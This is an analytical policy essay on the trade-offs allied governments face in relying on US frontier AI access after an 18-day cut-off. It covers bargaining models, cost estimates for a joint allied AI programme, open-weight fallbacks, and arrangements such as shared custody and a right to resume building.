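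Allied governments mostly responded by asking for more access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the European Commission wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic and in the meantime had access to an OpenAI model for cyberdefence. The Commission added that EU law was not up for negotiation. An official from the United Arab Emirates wanted trusted partners to help set the controls rather than have them imposed. The US Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

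The disagreement was unresolved when NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Before the summit, The Next Web described European allies as frustrated by weeks of sudden changes in American policy. A State Department spokesperson said every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", although Washington had only just restored access to two of them. The department's cyber bureau did not plan to send anyone to the summit. Jeanne Shaheen, a US senator, said she would attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not alienate them over access.

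### Losing access and losing an ally in war

The shutdown lasted 18 days, about 5% of a year. If a shutdown that long happened every year, q would be 0.95, and T would be less than 0.3 higher than with perfect access. The actual loss was smaller because the models were three days old and the older ones still worked. But customers did not know on 12 June that the shutdown would last only 18 days, and a state under cyberattack could lose far more than average in two weeks.

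Allies that abandon a partner in war usually do so because fighting would be terrible for them. Supplying AI earns the guarantor's companies money, so in ordinary times access should be more reliable than defence. But access is also easier to cut off, because the guarantor loses some sales and goodwill and can reverse the decision within weeks. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that Washington acted in June for domestic reasons and did not seriously consider the effect on allies. Allied governments can hardly predict an order that has nothing to do with them, though they can try to judge whether a guarantor would fight for them.

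A cut-off also leaves less time to prepare. A state that sees an army gathering on its border may have weeks to find out whether its ally will help, while the June order took effect immediately. A state cannot stockpile access the way it stores ammunition or Japan stores plutonium, because a model on a company's computers is useful only while the company keeps answering requests. It can keep software the model has already repaired and copies of open-weight models.

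Access to an ally's AI has one advantage over a promise of defence, because governments can see every day whether the access works but learn whether an ally will fight only when a war comes. A short cut-off in peacetime warns them to arrange an alternative before a longer one.

### Making access more dependable

Five days after the order, Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on what countries want from AI. The resulting memo, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, suggests that the United States could offer assured access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments. This resembles the bargain in the formula, but the memo doesn't propose that the other country stop building its own AI.

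The memo also explains why such an offer might fail. Many governments don't see the United States as a credible long-term partner. The bargain works best for countries with something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and it is unclear what others could offer. Safety commitments mean little to governments that worry more about losing jobs than about catastrophic risks from AI.

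Leicht would rather have allies bargain with AI developers than with the US government, which can bring in unrelated demands, as it did when it raised food safety standards in technology talks with Britain. A country would let a developer build a large data centre, and the developer would promise customers there the same models that American customers get. A big data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a country that could get a gigawatt running in one to two years would have something valuable to offer. The developer would then have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions.

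Reed objected that companies would be powerless if the US government decided to cut off access, especially in a crisis. Leicht accepts that a data centre does less to secure access to the most sensitive models. He thinks allied companies and agencies would have to meet shared security standards to get those models, and that the standards would inevitably cover their ties to China. That would raise q, but also the autonomy cost k, because the ally would be letting Washington influence its companies' business with China.

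Rasser proposes an American agency with legal powers to review the security risks of frontier models, along with milder measures than a worldwide shutdown. The agency and American allies could eventually recognise each other's reviews. Such rules would help most with failures like the one in June, when the government hurriedly used a tool designed for something else. It is also unclear whether the law treats a foreigner's request to a model on an American computer as an export, since the foreigner never receives the model itself.

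Other proposals accept that access will sometimes fail and try to limit the damage. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* proposes such a strategy for Australia's access to frontier AI. Brookings describes a similar aim for middle powers, to keep enough capacity, choice and bargaining power that dependence doesn't turn into subordination. To do this, a government might buy from several suppliers and keep a weaker model ready for essential services. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments were reaching a similar conclusion, that they would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

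Managed dependence is cheap, and most allies will probably choose it. Its weakness is that the main American suppliers all answer to the same government. In June, Washington restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so buying from both would not have given an ally the newest models.

### A frontier programme shared among allies

Leicht estimates that a group of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier developer. He warns that his figures could be far off, but thinks they are the right order of magnitude.

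| Item | Leicht's estimate ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents in the first 18 months | 3 |

He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, because he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their relations with Washington. Members would have to commit most of their money irrevocably, since the United States could try to tempt them away one at a time.

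The project would still depend on American chips and, at first, on American AI agents to write its code. Leicht's answer is what he calls a coercion shield. If Washington blocked chip sales, the members would restrict the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. He thinks this might work but calls it highly risky, because it would use up leverage that could otherwise secure access.

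Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They cite projections that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, sums that several countries could afford together. They also find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

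The two estimates are so far apart mainly because they count different things. The blueprint's figures cover one training run and one cluster. Leicht's also cover years of experiments, the AI agents that do much of a developer's work, and salaries high enough to attract people from American companies. A lasting programme needs all of these, so his total is the better guide to what members would have to spend. The blueprint suggests that new methods could make up for a smaller budget, but richer developers can look for them too.

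Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that newer techniques let data centres in different countries work on the same training run, so members could pool their chips without putting them all in one place. But they add that nobody has demonstrated the most attractive of these techniques at the scale of the largest models, and that Europe has only about a tenth of America's working AI computing power.

The other attraction of a joint programme is that members would get a vote on how to train and test the models, though they would still face the risks of everyone else's models.

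Under Belfield's plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the guarantor, the United States, would lead a partnership of allied governments and companies. The partnership would start with a pilot project and gradually absorb the separate programmes, with access to advanced chips as the main incentive to join. This would remove the danger that Washington might try to stop the project. But allies would own a share of a project that Washington led, and their votes might not protect them if Washington wanted to cut them off.

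Leicht doesn't expect his project to happen and, for now, prefers access deals. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises his honesty about the price but worries that the essay could be used to argue for doing nothing. The worry is reasonable because Leicht also dismisses the cheaper option of a developer that stays a few months behind. He argues that if Washington restricts the frontier, such a developer would have little to copy and its models wouldn't be good enough, and if Washington doesn't, the country could simply buy the better models. But access might also come and go, as it did in June, and then a somewhat weaker model would be well worth having.

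### How much better the frontier has to be

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), defines the "frontier premium" as the gap between the best AI systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. The value of a weaker model depends on this gap.

The example can include this gap. Suppose an open-weight model would earn the state a share *b* of its own asset's income, and ignore the cost of running it. When frontier access fails, the state falls back on the open model, so its expected income is

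[aq + b(1 − q)]y

The frontier premium is (a − b)y. Paying for access is worthwhile only if q(a − b)y exceeds the fee. The table shows the payment T that the state would need in return for giving up its own asset.

| Share of income from an open model (b) | Paid access, q = 0.9 | Paid access, q = 0.5 | Open models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
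| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

An open model that generates half the income almost halves the damage from unreliable access, reducing T from 3.3 to 1.8. If it generates 80% of the income, the state does best to cancel its subscription and use only the open model.

The advantage of a frontier model varies by use. A model three months old is good enough to schedule hospital appointments, but it may miss security flaws that an attacker's newer model finds. The Stanford memo therefore advises governments to work out which tasks need only "good enough" AI. A state could then run most of its services on open models and save its bargaining power for getting access to frontier models for the few services that need them.

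Open models also have weaknesses. Abecassis and colleagues note that the licence for Meta's Llama models prohibits most military uses. They also expect security agencies to press developers to stop publishing weights as models become more dangerous. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and RUSI reports that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Beijing couldn't take back a model that Singapore had already downloaded, but it could stop Alibaba from publishing the next one. If a state kept relying on the old copy, *b* would fall each year.

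Winter-Levy considers the premium together with the speed of progress. If the premium stays small, countries gain most by putting AI to use, and faster progress mainly means they have to adopt it sooner. If the premium is large but progress is slow, reliable access is worth significant concessions, and a state that loses access has some time to recover.

The worst case for a protected state is a large premium with fast progress, which the article calls "Chokepoint World". The United States would then have both the means and the motive to keep its best models at home. The case for a shared programme is strongest in this scenario, but the programme would also be hardest to carry out, because the frontier would keep advancing while the members raised the money. The article recommends that some countries instead find a place in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to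 cut them off, and it describes such leverage as useful in almost every scenario.

### When today's promise changes tomorrow's bargaining

So far T has been what the state gives the guarantor in a bargain that both sides keep. But a state that stops building its own AI may find it harder each year to start again, and the guarantor could then ask for more than T.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this problem with two states that divide territory. In each round, the first state demands a share of the total, and the second either accepts or goes to war. The chance of winning a war depends on how much territory each state held in the previous round. If the second state concedes land, it therefore also loses some bargaining power in later rounds.

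In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Let *x* be the first state's share, *c* the second state's cost of war, and δ the weight that states put on the next round compared with this one. The first state's best demand is

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + c(1 − δ)²

With c = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, the first state takes another tenth of the territory each round. Starting from an equal division, the second state disappears after five rounds. It never fights because each slice is just small enough that war would be no better. If the states care much more about the future (δ = 0.9), each slice is only 0.4% of the territory, and the second state still disappears, but after 125 rounds.

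The process can also stop by itself. If territory has half as much effect on the chance of winning, and the cost and δ = 0.9 stay the same, the first state ends up with 58% and asks for no more. Fearon calls this defence dominance. Under offence dominance, where small gains in territory greatly improve the odds, whichever side starts far enough ahead takes everything or nearly everything.

War becomes possible when a single concession would cause a jump in one state's power, for example by giving it a foothold across a river. The other state may prefer to fight at once, because the first can't commit to not demanding more after it has crossed.

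Allies don't usually threaten each other with war, but the protected state can threaten to leave the alliance and build its own AI, which would be slow and expensive. If access works well and rebuilding stays feasible, this threat limits the guarantor to asking for a little more. If frontier AI soon speeds up its own development, each year without a programme could weaken the state's position much more, and a sensible government might refuse the bargain at the outset.

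The amounts can be large even in the simple example. Suppose the state accepts access at q = 0.9 with a payment of 1.1, which leaves it with the equivalent of 99 a year, the same as with its own asset and no ally. If it later left, it would have 92 a year until it had rebuilt the asset. If rebuilding took two years, the state would average 97.6 a year over ten years. The guarantor could then take up to 1.4 a year from it, through higher fees or new demands, before the state would rather leave. If rebuilding took eight years, the guarantor could take up to 5.6 a year, far more than it had paid. If open models earned the state half the asset's income during those eight years, the limit would fall to 3.2.

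Rebuilding is probably getting harder. Leicht guesses that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the shared programme's cost, because chips would be scarcer and American companies further ahead.

Frontier AI differs from territory in two ways that make the outlook less bleak for the protected state. First, total wealth is growing, so the state can become richer even as its bargaining power declines. Second, the guarantor's lead may grow whatever the state does, so a country that would have fallen behind anyway loses little bargaining power by promising not to build its own frontier AI. The promise is more dangerous for a country, or a group of countries, that could have kept up.

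### Promises that are harder to take back

**Shared custody** of models is one of several arrangements that might limit what the guarantor could demand later. The guarantor would send each new model to secure chips in the ally's territory, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. An ally's copy would then have kept working through the June shutdown if Washington had already approved the transfer. But if both sides had to agree before the ally could use the copy, it would be little better than ordinary access.

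A copy also goes out of date. Suppose it earns 90% of the asset's income at first and loses a third of its value each year without updates. It would earn 60% after one year and 40% after two. That might be enough time to find another supplier, but not to build a frontier developer from nothing. The guarantor would also worry about theft, since every copy abroad gives spies another target.

**Mutual dependence** would let the ally hurt the guarantor in return. The Netherlands makes chipmaking machines and South Korea makes memory chips, and American AI developers need both. But this didn't protect either country in June. Leverage deters a government only if officials think about it before they act, and Leicht's account suggests they didn't. The Stanford memo adds that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers. Better AI might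 help them find substitutes sooner.

Data centres are harder to replace quickly. If an American company ran a large share of its services from Norway, cutting off Norway would put that capacity at risk. The company would feel the loss at once and have good reason to complain in Washington. But chips age within a few years, so the arrangement would protect Norway only as long as the company kept investing there.

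A **right to resume building** would address the underlying problem, which is that leaving gets harder over time. The treaty could release the ally from its promise if access stopped for, say, 30 days. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a broader exit, which lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. But a legal right is of little use to a country without the engineers and chips to train large models, and the guarantor could refuse to sell it chips just when it wanted to resume.

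The right is therefore worth having only with the standby capacity that Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend for Europe. The ally would keep enough chips on its own soil to train a larger model, and a team that trains smaller ones. A guarantor might object that this is most of a frontier programme, much as the United States objected to Japan's reprocessing plant. But the standby capacity would reassure the ally, and without it a cautious government would ask for a much higher payment or refuse to sign.

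The ally should ask for as much as possible in advance, because promises about the future are the weak part of the bargain. A promise of access in 2030 depends on who is US president and how far ahead American AI has moved. Chips in the ally's own data centres, trained engineers and a working copy of this year's model would still be there if the promise failed.
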